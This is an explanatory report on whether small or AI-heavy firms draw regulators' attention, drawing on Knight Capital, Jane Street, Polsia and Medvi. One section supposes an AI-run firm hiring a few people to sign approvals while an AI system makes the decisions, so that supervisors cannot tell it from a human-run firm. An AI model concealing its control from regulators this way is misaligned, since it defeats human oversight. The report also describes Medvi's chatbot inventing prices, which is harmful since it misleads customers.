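Regulators respond much faster to market disruption than they would to an unusual number of employees. On August 1, 2012, software at Knight Capital, a US market maker with more than a thousand employees, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

The SEC explained the failure in an October 2013 order. A technician installing new code on Knight's eight order-routing servers missed one, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier. The new software reused a signal that had once activated that function, so the eighth server ran it when customers' orders arrived. The function no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept buying and selling. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

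People could see the trouble at Knight without knowing how it was staffed. Prices and trading volumes moved strangely in public view, and Knight announced its loss the next day.

The SEC found fault with how people supervised the software. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The unwanted positions built up in an account that Knight's risk controls didn't link to a limit on the whole firm's exposure.

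This was the SEC's first case under the market access rule, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty. The SEC also found that the chief executive's certificate was defective because it didn't certify that the controls complied with the rule.

Knight's case suggests that counting employees would have been a poor way to find the danger, because the firm had plenty of people and some of them had received the emails. RTS 6, which the EU adopted four years later, requires safeguards that might have helped, including alerts designed for the staff who monitor trading and a way to cancel every order at once.

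### Jane Street in India

India's case against Jane Street is about how the firm's trades allegedly affected prices. On July 3, 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued an interim order accusing Jane Street of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. SEBI put the firm's unlawful gains at about 48.4 billion rupees (roughly $570 million at the time).

SEBI alleged that Jane Street bought bank shares and related futures, which pushed the index up, while building a much larger position in options, contracts that would pay out if the index fell. According to SEBI, it then sold the shares and futures, losing some money on them but making far more on the options.

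SEBI says the inquiry began in April 2024, after press reports about a lawsuit in the United States. Jane Street had accused a rival, Millennium Management, and two former employees of using a secret trading strategy that turned out to involve Indian options. Jane Street reportedly made about $1 billion in profit from the strategy in a single year.

High earnings did help draw attention in this case, which gives the staffing argument some support. But the attention went to a $1 billion profit from one strategy in one market, which came to light because the firm went to court to protect the strategy. An investigator could see that the profit was unusual without calculating profit per employee.

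Jane Street denies manipulating the market (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). It has told the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI, that surveillance reports by India's National Stock Exchange found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). If that is right, the people responsible for monitoring the trading reached a different view from SEBI's.

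Jane Street and SEBI are now arguing before the tribunal over the firm's request for detailed order data, including who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI told the tribunal that the firm was asking for an "absurd" amount of data and trying to delay the investigation, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026). On October 21, 2026, the tribunal said it would rule later, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). SEBI said it was still investigating the case. It had barred Jane Street from trading in India, but lifted the ban after the firm placed the disputed sum in escrow.

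SEBI has since made similar accusations against much less famous traders. In September 2026 it acted against two related entities, alleging that they used futures trades to distort share prices and profit on options. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) reports that they targeted smaller, less frequently traded stocks. SEBI's case again rests on the pattern of trades.

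### Traders outside the rules

Many people and firms that trade with their own money are outside some or all of these rules. The US market access rule applies to brokers and dealers. A firm that trades only for itself through a broker, and isn't a dealer, is the broker's customer. The broker must apply its limits to the customer's orders, but the customer's chief executive doesn't have to certify anything. FINRA's registration rule doesn't cover the customer's programmers either, since they don't work for a FINRA member.

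An EU firm that trades only its own money through an ordinary broker also generally needs no authorization as an investment firm. But if it trades as a member of an exchange, the EU's main requirements for algorithmic trading apply even if it is exempt from authorization. If it sends orders through another firm's direct connection, ESMA holds the provider of that connection responsible. When the customer isn't an investment firm, the provider bears that responsibility alone.

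The provider then has to do some of the checking that a regulator would otherwise do. Before accepting a customer, it must look at who owns and governs the business, what strategies it will use and who handles its errors. It must reassess the customer every year, taking account of any changes in staffing. Few rules require a private firm to consider another firm's staffing. A business that had never had employees would show no change, though the provider might still ask who was responsible for its trading.

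Another gap concerns AI systems that recommend trades but don't place them. If an AI system picks a share and a person decides the price, quantity and timing and enters the order by hand, the trade isn't algorithmic trading under either FINRA's definition or ESMA's. That could be true even if the person followed every recommendation without thinking. These rules cover software that shapes orders and don't address who really controls the business.

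### Could an AI-run firm meet these rules?

An AI-run firm with no employees could not comply with RTS 6 if it applied to trade as an EU investment firm, because it would have nobody to approve its algorithms or answer a regulator's call. In this one area, having no staff would break the rules, not just look unusual. The authorities could discover the lack of staff when they considered the firm's application, without waiting for a tax return that showed revenue and no payroll.

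An AI-run firm that hired a few qualified people would be harder to recognize. Those people could register, sign the approvals and watch the screens while an AI system chose the strategies, set the budget and decided whom to hire. On paper, this firm would look much like a small, highly automated trading firm.

Supervisors would have a better chance of telling an AI-run firm from one run by people if they questioned the staff. RTS 6 requires risk and compliance staff to have enough knowledge to follow up on alerts and enough authority to challenge the traders. An examiner could ask when they last stopped a strategy and whether the firm accepted their decision. Staff who had never refused anything might be rubber-stamping an AI system's choices, or little might have gone wrong at their firm.

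There is a strong case that regulators accept automated decisions, but they attach conditions that most other businesses never face. Software companies and online shops generally don't have to register the people who design their systems or name somebody who can switch those systems off. An AI-run firm in those industries would avoid the requirements that make a trading firm without staff unlawful in the EU, but there would also be no record of regulators examining firms like it and allowing them to continue.

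## How few people can a software company have, and has the one-person billion-dollar company arrived?

One person can run a software company that takes in millions of dollars a year, and at least one founder was doing so in 2008. But by early December 2026, no publicly known company with only one person working in it was worth $1 billion. Software companies are a better test of the staffing argument than trading firms, because most of them can operate without applying to a regulator, which would ask who works there.

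### Why software revenue can grow without staff

A software company writes a program once and can sell it any number of times, because an extra copy costs almost nothing. An app that charges $20 a month takes in $240,000 a year from 1,000 subscribers and $24 million from 100,000. All 100,000 use the same program, so the company doesn't need a hundred times as many programmers.

More customers do create other work, but a founder can buy most of it as a service:

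- **Hosting.** A cloud provider rents out computers and adds more when traffic rises.
- **Payments.** A payment processor charges the customers' cards. At a typical US fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents, it would keep about $1.06 million of the $24 million.
- **Sales tax.** A company called a merchant of record can act as the legal seller. It works out the tax in each place, collects it and pays it to the authorities.
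- **Support.** An outside call center or a chatbot answers questions.

In *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?*, Confino (2024) quotes the investor James Currier, who contrasts one-person unicorns (startups worth at least $1 billion) with Ford, where purchasing, manufacturing, sales and other functions have separate buildings. Another investor, Alex Gurevich, thinks tiny companies are better suited to making consumer software than business software, because business customers expect regular service and stronger security.

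AI tools add to what a founder can buy, but they also weaken the point about copying, because running an AI model costs money every time a customer uses it. Nolan (2026), in *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams*, reports that lean startups can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars a month on AI. J.P. Eggers, who teaches entrepreneurship at New York University, told her that these bills can rival the salaries they replace. A company like that has no payroll, but a large, regular expense still appears in its accounts.

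### Small companies and their figures

Companies with few employees sold for very large sums before the current AI tools existed. Most of the headcounts and prices below come from Nolan, and those for the dating site Plenty of Fish come from Confino.

| Company | Sold to | Employees | Price | Price per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, 2012 | Facebook | about 13 | about $1 billion | $77 million |
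| WhatsApp, 2014 | Facebook | about 55 | up to $19 billion | $345 million |
| Mojang (maker of Minecraft), 2014 | Microsoft | about 40 | $2.5 billion | $63 million |
| Plenty of Fish, 2015 | Match Group | about 75 | $575 million | $7.7 million |

A company's sale price per employee can be very different from its revenue per employee. Instagram had no revenue when Facebook agreed to buy it. WhatsApp had about $10.2 million in revenue in 2013, according to accounts that Facebook later filed with the SEC. That is roughly $185,000 per employee, which is unremarkable for a software company, so anyone looking for unusual revenue per employee would have missed WhatsApp just before it sold for billions.

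In 2008, Plenty of Fish made $10 million in profit with its founder, Markus Frind, as its only employee. He hired about 75 people before he sold the company, which suggests that he found additional staff useful.

Revenue or profit per employee is much higher at a few companies today. According to a 2026 post on the Chinese portal Sina, Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, has 40 employees and $500 million in yearly revenue. That is $12.5 million per employee, slightly more than at Jane Street. The post is a weak source, and its headcount may be out of date, since press reports already put Midjourney's staff at about 40 in 2023, when its revenue was reportedly $200 million.

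Telegram, the messaging service, had about 50 full-time employees in early 2024, according to press reports. Its founder, Pavel Durov, put its revenue for that year at more than $1 billion, or over $20 million per employee. That ratio excludes the contractors Telegram pays to moderate content.

Tether's figures per employee are even higher, though it is closer to a fund than to a software company. It issues digital tokens that are meant to be worth a dollar each, invests the dollars it receives, largely in US government debt, and keeps the interest. It reported more than $13 billion in profit for 2024. If it had between 100 and 200 employees, as press reports suggested, it made between $65 million and $130 million per employee. Its profit depends mainly on the size of its reserves and on interest rates, which have little to do with automation.

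Most small AI companies are far below these levels. Fortune (2026) reports that TurboAI, which turns lecture notes into flashcards and quizzes, brings in about $1 million a month with 13 employees, the same number Instagram had when Facebook bought it. That is about $920,000 per employee a year.

AI seems to reduce how many people a startup needs. Rembrand Koning and his co-authors studied 50,000 startups and found that those focused on AI often needed 25% fewer employees, iFeng reports. But startups were already shrinking before that. Eggers told Nolan that a one-year-old company had seven to nine people fifteen or twenty years ago but only three or four a couple of years ago, partly because hiring contractors became easier.

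### Base44 and the work that was hard to hand over

Maor Shlomo built a company with more than 100 employees before founding Base44, which lets people create software by describing it to a chatbot. Base44 launched in February 2025, and the website company Wix bought it that June for $80 million.

Shlomo tracked how he spent his time, then automated what he could. According to Nolan, Shlomo's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) sorted user feedback, looked for problems on the site and tested new code. Another program turned his code changes into marketing posts. He built a customer support bot but shut it down after two weeks, because reading the complaints himself kept him close to the product.

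At first nobody else could watch the site overnight, so Shlomo set an alarm for every two or three hours. One night this let him catch a failure within ten minutes. He eventually sold the company partly because he lacked the marketing expertise to make it global.

Base44 had eight employees when it was sold, TechCrunch reported at the time, though people often cite it as a one-person success. Shlomo was its only founder and owner. The $80 million price works out at $10 million per employee, close to Plenty of Fish's figure from ten years earlier.

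### The forecasts by Altman and Amodei

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, popularized the idea of a one-person billion-dollar company. In an interview that Confino reported in February 2024, Altman said he and other technology chief executives had a betting pool on the year the first such company would appear. He called it unimaginable without AI and said it "now will happen". Confino took him to mean a founder who reaches a billion-dollar valuation without hiring anyone.

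At Anthropic's developer conference in May 2025, Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram who was then Anthropic's chief product officer, asked chief executive Dario Amodei when the first billion-dollar company with one employee would appear. Amodei answered 2026, with 70 to 80% confidence, according to notes by the blogger 宝玉 on *A Conversation with Dario and Daniela Amodei*.

Amodei expected the company to be in a field where making money requires little dealing with people and institutions. He put proprietary trading first, in which a firm trades with its own money, and also mentioned developer tools and businesses that can automate their customer service.

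He returned to the forecast at the next conference, on May 6, 2026. daax-dev's *A Conversation with Dario Amodei & Daniela Amodei* (2026) quotes him as saying that there had been two-person companies worth $1 billion and one-person companies worth several hundred million. He called the seven months left in the year "an eternity on the exponential". Eastern Eye's *Anthropic CEO says first one-person £740 million AI company could emerge* reports that he considered the forecast on track. As 宝玉 points out, he didn't name the two-person companies, so outsiders can't check how many contractors they used or who valued them.

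Amodei has a commercial interest in the forecast, since his company sells the tools that would make it come true. But he also said the bet might miss the larger change, which he expects to be AI working inside teams and organizations. According to the Sina post, Altman has recently talked about three-person teams directing large numbers of AI agents. In 2023, Currier had already predicted a three-person unicorn, arguing that people who work alone get lonely and make bad decisions.

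Confino also reported a forecast by Gurevich, which has fared worse so far. Gurevich thought the first one-person unicorn was unlikely to be an AI company itself, but the best-known candidates from the software industry, including Base44, sell AI products.

### Ben Broca's company

The best-documented recent case is Polsia, whose founder, Ben Broca (Ben Cera in some reports), has no employees. The Currency's *The rise of million dollar companies with just one employee* reports that he launched Polsia in December 2025, has about 10,000 paying customers and expects $10 million in revenue in 2026. GTMnow described the company as 14 months old when it raised money in mid-2026, so he may have started work on it well before the launch.

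Polsia sells an AI system that builds and runs businesses for its customers. In an interview in *The one-person unicorn* (Garfinkle, 2026), Broca said that a customer supplies an idea and the system builds the product, fixes bugs, answers support requests and runs advertisements. Every night it does more work and emails the customer a summary of that work and a plan for the next day.

In March 2026 Broca announced that Polsia had a run rate of $4.5 million, which is recent revenue projected over a whole year, and by June he was reporting nearly $10 million. Both figures come from Broca, and Garfinkle is openly skeptical of revenue claims by AI startups. If revenue rose steadily between March and June and then stayed at the June rate, Polsia would take in less than $10 million during 2026. To reach $10 million, it would need more than $1 million a month in the second half of the year.

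Chowdhry reports in *Polsia* that Broca raised $30 million for Polsia at a valuation of $250 million. If the valuation includes the new money, the investors bought 12% of the company. Broca described Polsia as having "one human" and "zero employees", but if it is a corporation, he would normally count as its employee.

AI does much of the work at Polsia:

- It answers Broca's emails and customers' questions, signs up subscribers and grants refunds.
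- It helps him write and debug code.
- It follows the company's figures as they change.
- It handled most of the fundraising, which the public could watch on a dashboard.

henrythe9th, in *How a Solo Founder Cloned Himself With AI*, got most of the material for a profile of Broca from this AI agent, after only a brief call with Broca himself. The agent refused to help him estimate the company's revenue, so it had some ability to protect confidential information.

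Broca makes the larger decisions and, according to iFeng, enjoys not having to compromise with anyone. When the fees for Anthropic's Claude models made him lose money on many customers, he switched to free Chinese models. He also decided not to hire, which he says has saved him millions of dollars in engineers' salaries. He gets legal advice from an outside law firm and technical support from a company that runs infrastructure for AI agents. It is unclear how much of the deal with investors the AI system negotiated, but someone with legal authority had to sign it.

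Polsia is therefore a highly automated firm, not an AI-run one, though some of its customers' businesses may be closer to AI-run firms. henrythe9th counted more than 5,900 companies on the platform. A customer who reads the nightly email and changes the plan still runs the business, but if a customer never opens the email, the AI system is making the decisions. Both businesses have the same kind of owner and no employees. The number of customers in each group is unknown, as is the number whose businesses earn anything.

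Bloomberg Adria's *Jedan zaposleni, 250 miliona dolara i problem koji tek dolazi* (2026) raises a different concern, asking who holds the data of the people who receive these businesses' emails and visit their websites, and how much room there is for error. A data protection authority could pursue those questions after a single complaint, without knowing how many people worked for the business.

### Has the billion-dollar company arrived?

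"Billion-dollar" can refer to a company's valuation, its sale price or its yearly revenue. A valuation is the price implied when investors buy part of a company. Polsia's investors paid $30 million, and nobody has offered $250 million for the whole company. A sale price is firmer evidence of a company's worth, because a buyer pays it for the entire business. Revenue measures only sales, so a company with $1 billion in revenue can still lose money.

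"One-person" is just as ambiguous. It may mean that a company had one founder, that it has one person on its payroll, or that one person does all its work. Dan Sutera, a startup founder whom Confino interviewed, would add a caveat to the label if a company reached $1 billion by using contractors for design and coding.

Even the narrower definitions can be hard to apply. Claire Vo founded ChatPRD, which makes an AI tool for product managers, and iFeng reports that she ran it alone for nine months and then hired an engineer. But International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) reported in November that Vo was still the company's only full-time human employee, working with nine AI agents. The engineer may have left, or may work part-time or as a contractor.

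Here is how the forecast stood in early December 2026 under each combination of meanings.

| Who counts | $1 billion valuation | $1 billion sale | $1 billion yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One founder, any number of employees | Reached long before current AI tools | Reached long before current AI tools | Reached long before current AI tools |
| Nobody but the founder on the payroll, contractors allowed | No publicly known case | No publicly known case | No confirmed case |
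| Nobody else doing any work, including contractors and outside firms | No publicly known case | No publicly known case | No publicly known case |

The top row's condition, having a single founder, is easy to meet. Amazon had one founder, as did 36.3% of new startups in the first half of 2025, according to figures from the startup software company Carta cited in the Sina post.

The middle row is closest to the question Krieger asked. Polsia reached a quarter of the required valuation, and Amodei's unnamed solo founders came somewhat closer. On revenue, the company most often said to have fulfilled the forecast is Medvi, an online health business whose reported sales are far larger than Polsia's. Nobody making these forecasts had bitcoin trusts in mind, though the ones that hold billions of dollars and have no employees would also qualify if the forecasts were read literally.

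Perhaps no company will ever reach the bottom row, because any company of that size would probably need at least an outside lawyer and accountant. Polsia already relies on other firms' staff.

So Amodei's forecast had not come true with less than four weeks left, unless such a company exists and has not been publicly reported. That is possible, particularly in trading, the field he thought most likely. A person who trades with their own money doesn't need investors, so their firm could be worth $1 billion without a funding round, a published valuation or a place in any list of startups.

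The $1 billion threshold matters less to the argument about staffing than to the people who bet on it, because a company with $10 million in revenue and one worker is already far outside the usual range for businesses without employees. Stripe has found several such companies among its customers.

### What authorities did about the small companies

Authorities have taken action against Tether and Telegram and over Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but none of the main cases was based on how few people those companies employed.

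The cases against Tether were about its reserves. In February 2021, Tether and its sister company, the cryptocurrency exchange Bitfinex, agreed to pay $18.5 million to settle an investigation by New York's attorney general, who found that they had hidden losses and misled customers about the backing for Tether's tokens. That October, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US financial regulator, fined Tether $41 million after finding that it had held enough dollars to back its tokens on only 27.6% of the days in a 26-month period from 2016 to 2018. The regulator accused Tether of making false statements about its reserves, though a larger finance department might have kept better records.

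In 2019 the SEC sued Telegram for selling $1.7 billion of digital tokens without registering the sale. The company settled the following year and agreed to return more than $1.2 billion to investors and pay an $18.5 million penalty. In August 2024 French police arrested Durov. Magistrates placed him under formal investigation over crimes committed on the platform, including the distribution of child sexual abuse material, and over his alleged refusal to give investigators information. Durov denies wrongdoing.

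Telegram's small staff may have indirectly affected its dealings with governments. In February 2025 Australia's online safety regulator fined the company almost A$1 million for responding roughly five months late to questions about terrorist and child abuse material. A service with around 50 employees and hundreds of millions of users could easily be slow to answer, though Telegram could also have chosen not to hurry.

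The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report how many people they assign to moderating content. Telegram said in early 2024 that it had about 41 million, just below the threshold. Because the requirement depends on the number of users, a software company with no staff and few users wouldn't have to report this figure.

Instagram and WhatsApp drew the attention of competition authorities because the buyer was Facebook. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook in December 2020, arguing that it had bought both companies to remove competitors, and lost in court in November 2025. Germany changed its merger law in 2017, partly because of WhatsApp's sale. Under the old law, whether a deal was reviewed depended mainly on the companies' revenue, and WhatsApp had very little. Germany can now review some deals worth more than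 €400 million even if the acquired company has low revenue. The change addressed the mismatch between price and revenue, not the small number of employees.

Polsia has publicized its lack of staff more than any of the other companies. Broca has told reporters and investors about it and posted about it online. The press accounts of his company mention no inquiry by any authority.

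## What brings regulators to automated online shops?

Regulators usually take an interest in an automated online shop because of what it sells, what it tells customers or how it charges them. The main US checks on online sellers depend on sales and payments, not on the number of employees. The most useful test case is Medvi, a US seller of weight-loss drugs with two employees and hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent it a warning letter in February 2026, but about thirty sellers got similar letters the same day, and the FDA had already warned a competitor with more than 2,000 employees.

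### One order, from advertisement to refund

Many online shops use drop shipping, in which the shop takes the order and a supplier sends the goods straight to the customer. Suppose a shop sells a desk lamp for $40. The supplier charges $18 including postage, advertising costs $12 for each lamp sold, and the payment processor keeps $1.46, which leaves the shop $8.54.

| Step | What software does | Outside firm, and what it checks about the seller |
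|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | Writes the ad and bids for space | The ad platform asks some advertisers for identity documents |
| Payment | Charges the card and screens for fraud | The payment processor asks who owns the business and who is in charge |
| Supplier | Forwards the order and pays for the lamp | The supplier mainly wants to be paid |
| Delivery | Sends the customer a tracking number | The carrier delivers the parcel and has little reason to check the shop |
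| Refund | Answers the complaint and returns the money | The card networks track how many payments customers dispute |

Nobody at the shop needs to do anything for this order. The owner chose the lamp, the supplier and the price, perhaps months earlier. In an AI-run shop, an AI system would have made those choices, and the order would look the same to every firm in the table. The payment processor makes the most thorough check, but that check is meant to identify who is legally responsible for the account, not how many people work at the shop.

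Such a shop is most likely to get into trouble over refunds. If the lamp arrives broken and the supplier won't take it back, the shop loses $31.46, the profit on nearly four other lamps. A shop with margins like these has a reason to make refunds difficult, and customers who can't get their money back complain to their banks and to the authorities.

### Checks that depend on sales

A shop that sells through a marketplace such as Amazon has to pass another check. The INFORM Consumers Act, a US law in force since June 2023, was meant to make it harder to sell stolen and counterfeit goods online. It covers anyone who makes at least 200 sales of new consumer products, worth at least $5,000 in total, through a marketplace within 12 months.

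The seller then has ten days to give the marketplace its bank details, tax number, email address and phone number, and the marketplace has ten days to verify them. A company must also provide either an identity document for somebody who acts on its behalf or an official record with its name and address. Once a seller takes $20,000 a year through the marketplace, its customers must be able to see its name, address and contact details, and whether another firm supplied the goods.

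The lamp shop would reach the first threshold at its 200th sale, with $8,000 in revenue, and the second at its 500th. The law requires information about suppliers but not about employees. A company could meet the law's identity requirement with a tax document that doesn't name a person, though Amazon also asks for a person's identity document.

The legal duty to check falls mainly on the marketplace. In September 2025 the shopping platform Temu agreed to pay $2 million to settle allegations that it had broken the act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, brought the case. The act doesn't cover a shop that sells only through its own website, as Medvi does.

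Payment processors also report sellers' takings to the IRS on Form 1099-K, with no minimum for card payments. Marketplaces and payment apps must report a seller only if the seller receives more than $20,000 in more than 200 transactions in a year. Congress lowered that threshold to $600 in 2021, but the IRS kept postponing the change, and Congress restored the old figures in 2025. The lamp shop would be over both figures with its 501st sale.

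The form gives the total for each month and the number of payments. If a shop received $400,000 in card payments and declared $150,000 in sales, the IRS could see the mismatch without knowing anything about its staff. Some mismatches have an innocent explanation, because the form includes money that the shop later refunded. A shop that declared all its sales would pass the comparison regardless of how many employees it had.

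### How two people sold $401 million of drugs

Medvi sells GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a hormone that regulates blood sugar and appetite. Matthew Gallagher started the company from his house in Los Angeles with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools. The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother)* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times profile, describes how he used AI to write the company's software and website, make its advertisements and answer customers.

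Medvi opened in September 2024 and got 300 customers in its first month. By the end of 2025 it had 250,000 customers and $401 million in sales for the year, with about $65 million in profit. Gallagher's only hire is his brother Elliot. In April 2026 the company was on track for $1.8 billion in sales that year, and some people took this as fulfilling Altman's forecast. It was then taking in more than $3 million a day. Sales of $3 million a day come to about $1.1 billion a year, so the projection seems to have depended on further growth.

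CareValidate and OpenLoop Health made this possible by handling the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance, which Gallagher couldn't supply. CareValidate sells software that connects patients with its network of online doctors and with pharmacies, so almost any business can start selling prescription drugs. OpenLoop Health provides a similar service. Medvi kept the branding, website, advertising, checkout and customer service, according to PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here*.

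A Medvi order therefore takes much the same route as the lamp, with a prescription added:

1. The customer sees an advertisement. It may come from an affiliate, an outside marketer whom Medvi pays for bringing in customers.
2. The customer gives a medical history on Medvi's website and pays.
3. A clinician from a partner's network decides whether to prescribe the drug.
4. A pharmacy prepares the drug and ships it.
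5. A chatbot answers questions, and the partners' call centers take calls.

People disagree about how carefully anyone carries out the third step. Darby Day, a customer in North Carolina, paid $279.99 for a month's supply of pills. He alleges that he never consulted a licensed professional and had to give only his medical history, height and weight, according to Fierce Healthcare's *White-label telehealth provider, pharmacy sued over 'snake oil' compounded oral GLP-1*.

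Medvi's two employees were a small fraction of the people who worked on its orders, many of whom were on other firms' payrolls. Besides the clinicians and pharmacists, Gallagher used two contract engineers, a law firm, an accounting firm and several advertising agencies. About $336 million of the $401 million went to costs. The largest was the telehealth platforms' fees, followed by marketing and software.

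Gallagher made the business decisions, so Medvi is a highly automated firm rather than an AI-run one. The chatbot did set a few drug prices by accident, because it made up figures and Gallagher honored them. When customers asked for a human, it transferred them to his cellphone, and he recalls more than 1,000 such calls before the partners took them over.

### The FDA letter and Medvi's denial

Medvi sells compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves and the FDA doesn't approve. Federal law generally forbids pharmacies from copying approved drugs this way, but it makes exceptions, including during shortages. *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026) notes that the FDA declared an end to the shortages of the two main GLP-1 drugs, one in December 2024 and the other in February 2025. Many sellers have since added ingredients such as vitamin B12 and argued that the result isn't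 a copy. The FDA would be interested in a business like that regardless of how many people it employed.

On February 20, 2026, the FDA wrote to Medvi about misleading claims. Medvi's website suggested that the company had made the drugs itself, and phrases such as "Same active ingredient as Wegovy® and Ozempic®" implied that the FDA had approved or evaluated the drugs. The agency warned that it could seize the products or go to court if Medvi didn't correct the violations.

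Dupré's *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients* quotes a statement in which Gallagher said that Medvi "has never received a letter from the FDA." The FDA's letter concerned the website medvi.io, which he said belonged to an affiliate. Medvi's own site is medvi.org.

The evidence is mostly against him. The FDA addressed the letter to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi" at an office in Newark, Delaware. Day's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) lists the same address for Medvi's registered agent, which receives the company's official mail. When Dupré's outlet, Futurism, first reported on medvi.io in May 2025, the site listed a medvi.org contact address for customers and didn't mention an affiliate. In December 2025, when the FDA found the violations, medvi.org's homepage also showed bottles with Medvi's name on them. An affiliate may well have run medvi.io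 by then, but Medvi didn't answer when Dupré asked who it was and when it took over.

### The lawsuits

In *The MEDVi Files*, Keeler (2026) found five lawsuits involving Medvi by early April 2026. Two customers sued over text messages they said they never agreed to receive. Medvi didn't respond to the first suit, and the customer later dropped it. In the second, Medvi admitted selling the drugs but denied sending unlawful texts.

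Dallas James filed the third suit, over spam email, in March 2026. He alleges that Medvi paid affiliates who sent messages with false sender details, including one with the postal address "123 Wellness Blvd, Healthtown, USA". He claims $1,000 for each email on behalf of at least 100,000 people. If each person received one email and the court awarded the full amount, Medvi would owe $100 million, more than its profit for 2025.

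Day sued OpenLoop and the pharmacy Triad Rx, but not Medvi. He alleges that the pills he bought through Medvi couldn't work, because the body can't absorb the drug in that form. He also alleges that Medvi was one of more than a dozen nearly identical online storefronts with OpenLoop behind them. OpenLoop has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that pharmacies may lawfully compound the drug and that Day has turned dissatisfaction with a treatment into a racketeering claim.

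The fifth case, over an unpaid bill, revealed the most about who was behind Medvi. When Day sued in November 2025, his lawyers could find no public information about who owned or managed the company. A month later The Offer, a marketing firm that had brought Medvi customers, sued over two invoices totaling $1,061,535. Gallagher told the court under oath that Medvi had the money but chose not to pay. As sole owner, he had personally guaranteed Medvi's debts to The Offer, so in March 2026 the judge allowed the marketing firm to secure its claim against his assets as well as Medvi's.

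The Offer could pursue a named human because it had asked for a guarantee when it signed the contract. It would have had the same reason to ask for one if an AI system had run Medvi.

### Medvi and Hims & Hers

Hims & Hers also sells drugs online, including many of the same kinds as Medvi, but has a conventional workforce. The figures below are for 2025, except Medvi's headcount, which is from early 2026.

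| | Medvi | Hims & Hers |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 2 | 2,442 |
| Revenue | $401 million | $2.4 billion |
| Revenue per employee | about $200 million | about $983,000 |
| Net profit margin | 16.2% | 5.5% |
| FDA warning letter | February 2026 | September 2025 |

Medvi's revenue per employee was about 200 times that of Hims, but Hims got its FDA letter five months earlier. Close Concerns' *FDA issues 30 warning letters to telehealth companies* (2026) lists the companies that received letters at the same time as Medvi. One of them, 24HrDoc, is also among the storefronts in Day's complaint. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA takes aim at misleading online claims for compounded GLP-1 drugs* (2026) reports 25 more letters in June 2026 and more than 40 from late 2025, so a company that got one was among roughly a hundred recipients and hardly stood out.

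The FDA worked from what anyone could see online. In FDA's *Zeuss LLC dba Zeuss* (2026), a letter sent to another seller on the same day as Medvi's, the agency says it reviewed the company's website in December 2025. The agency suggests that Zeuss identify who makes its drugs, supply a sample label and justify or remove its claims, but doesn't ask who works there. The letters to Zeuss and VIV RX list customer support email addresses, and at a highly automated shop a chatbot might be the first to read an email sent there.

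The timing also makes it unlikely that Medvi's headcount drew the FDA's attention. The FDA examined the websites about four months before the New York Times reported that Medvi had two employees, and Gallagher had told hardly anyone about the company before then.

In July 2026 the FTC, Utah, and Los Angeles County lawyers acting on behalf of California sued Hims. The FTC alleges that Hims charged customers for prescriptions before they had a chance to consult anyone, made subscriptions hard to cancel, and shared health information with advertising platforms. It says these practices led to numerous customer complaints. In November the FTC announced that five more states had joined the case (FTC, 2026). Hims calls the claims "baseless" (Hughes, 2026, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*).

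The FTC has brought similar cases against more than half a dozen online health companies, according to Perrone (2026), in *Telehealth companies keep exposing their customers' medical data. What should they do?* In September 2025, consumer groups asked the agency to investigate Medvi and five other sellers, Moneywise reports. One group objected to phrases such as "doctor-approved", which it thought would confuse customers about whether anyone had tested the drugs for safety.

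Hims drew regulators' attention with a workforce of 2,442, so Medvi's workforce of two isn't needed to explain the letter it received. But small firms may still get more letters than large ones with the same sales. Testing that would require knowing how many sellers the FDA looked at and how many people each employed. We also can't tell whether the IRS or a bank ever asked Medvi about its payroll, because such inquiries are confidential. And the comparison may not apply to shops that sell goods such as lamps, which get far less scrutiny than the FDA gives drug sellers.

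Medvi's headcount attracted journalists once the New York Times published it. Within days, reporters were going through the company's advertisements, and Buntz found more than 5,000 active ones, many under the names of doctors who appeared not to exist, including a "Professor Albust Dongledore". People online also questioned the revenue, and an accountant recommended an audit. This is the closest the case comes to the reaction expected under the staffing argument, though one of the more specific objections was that Medvi's web traffic looked too low for its sales. It also happened only because Gallagher had let a newspaper report how few people he employed. Futurism had found the misleading pictures on Medvi's website almost a year earlier without knowing the headcount.

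### Did having so few people cause the violations?

Headcount might matter indirectly. A company with two employees may have nobody to check its advertisements, read legal letters or supervise its affiliates, so it breaks the rules and regulators respond to the violation. If so, the staffing argument is roughly right that firms with few employees attract regulators, even though no official looks at the payroll.

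Parts of the Medvi case fit this pattern. The company failed to answer the first lawsuit, and its chatbot gave customers wrong prices and offered hair-loss drugs that it didn't sell. Gallagher told Business Insider that "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising came through affiliates, and that the company worked to remove advertisements with fake doctors when it found them. After the reporters asked questions, the number of active advertisements fell from more than 5,000 to about 2,800, so someone was evidently able to remove them when prompted.

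Checking the 5,000 advertisements earlier would have taken about 167 hours at two minutes each, or two weeks' work for two people. An AI system could do much of that work in an afternoon. New advertisements appear all the time, so the checking would have had to continue, but a company with $65 million in profit could have paid someone to do it. The lack of checking looks more like a choice than a result of having two employees.

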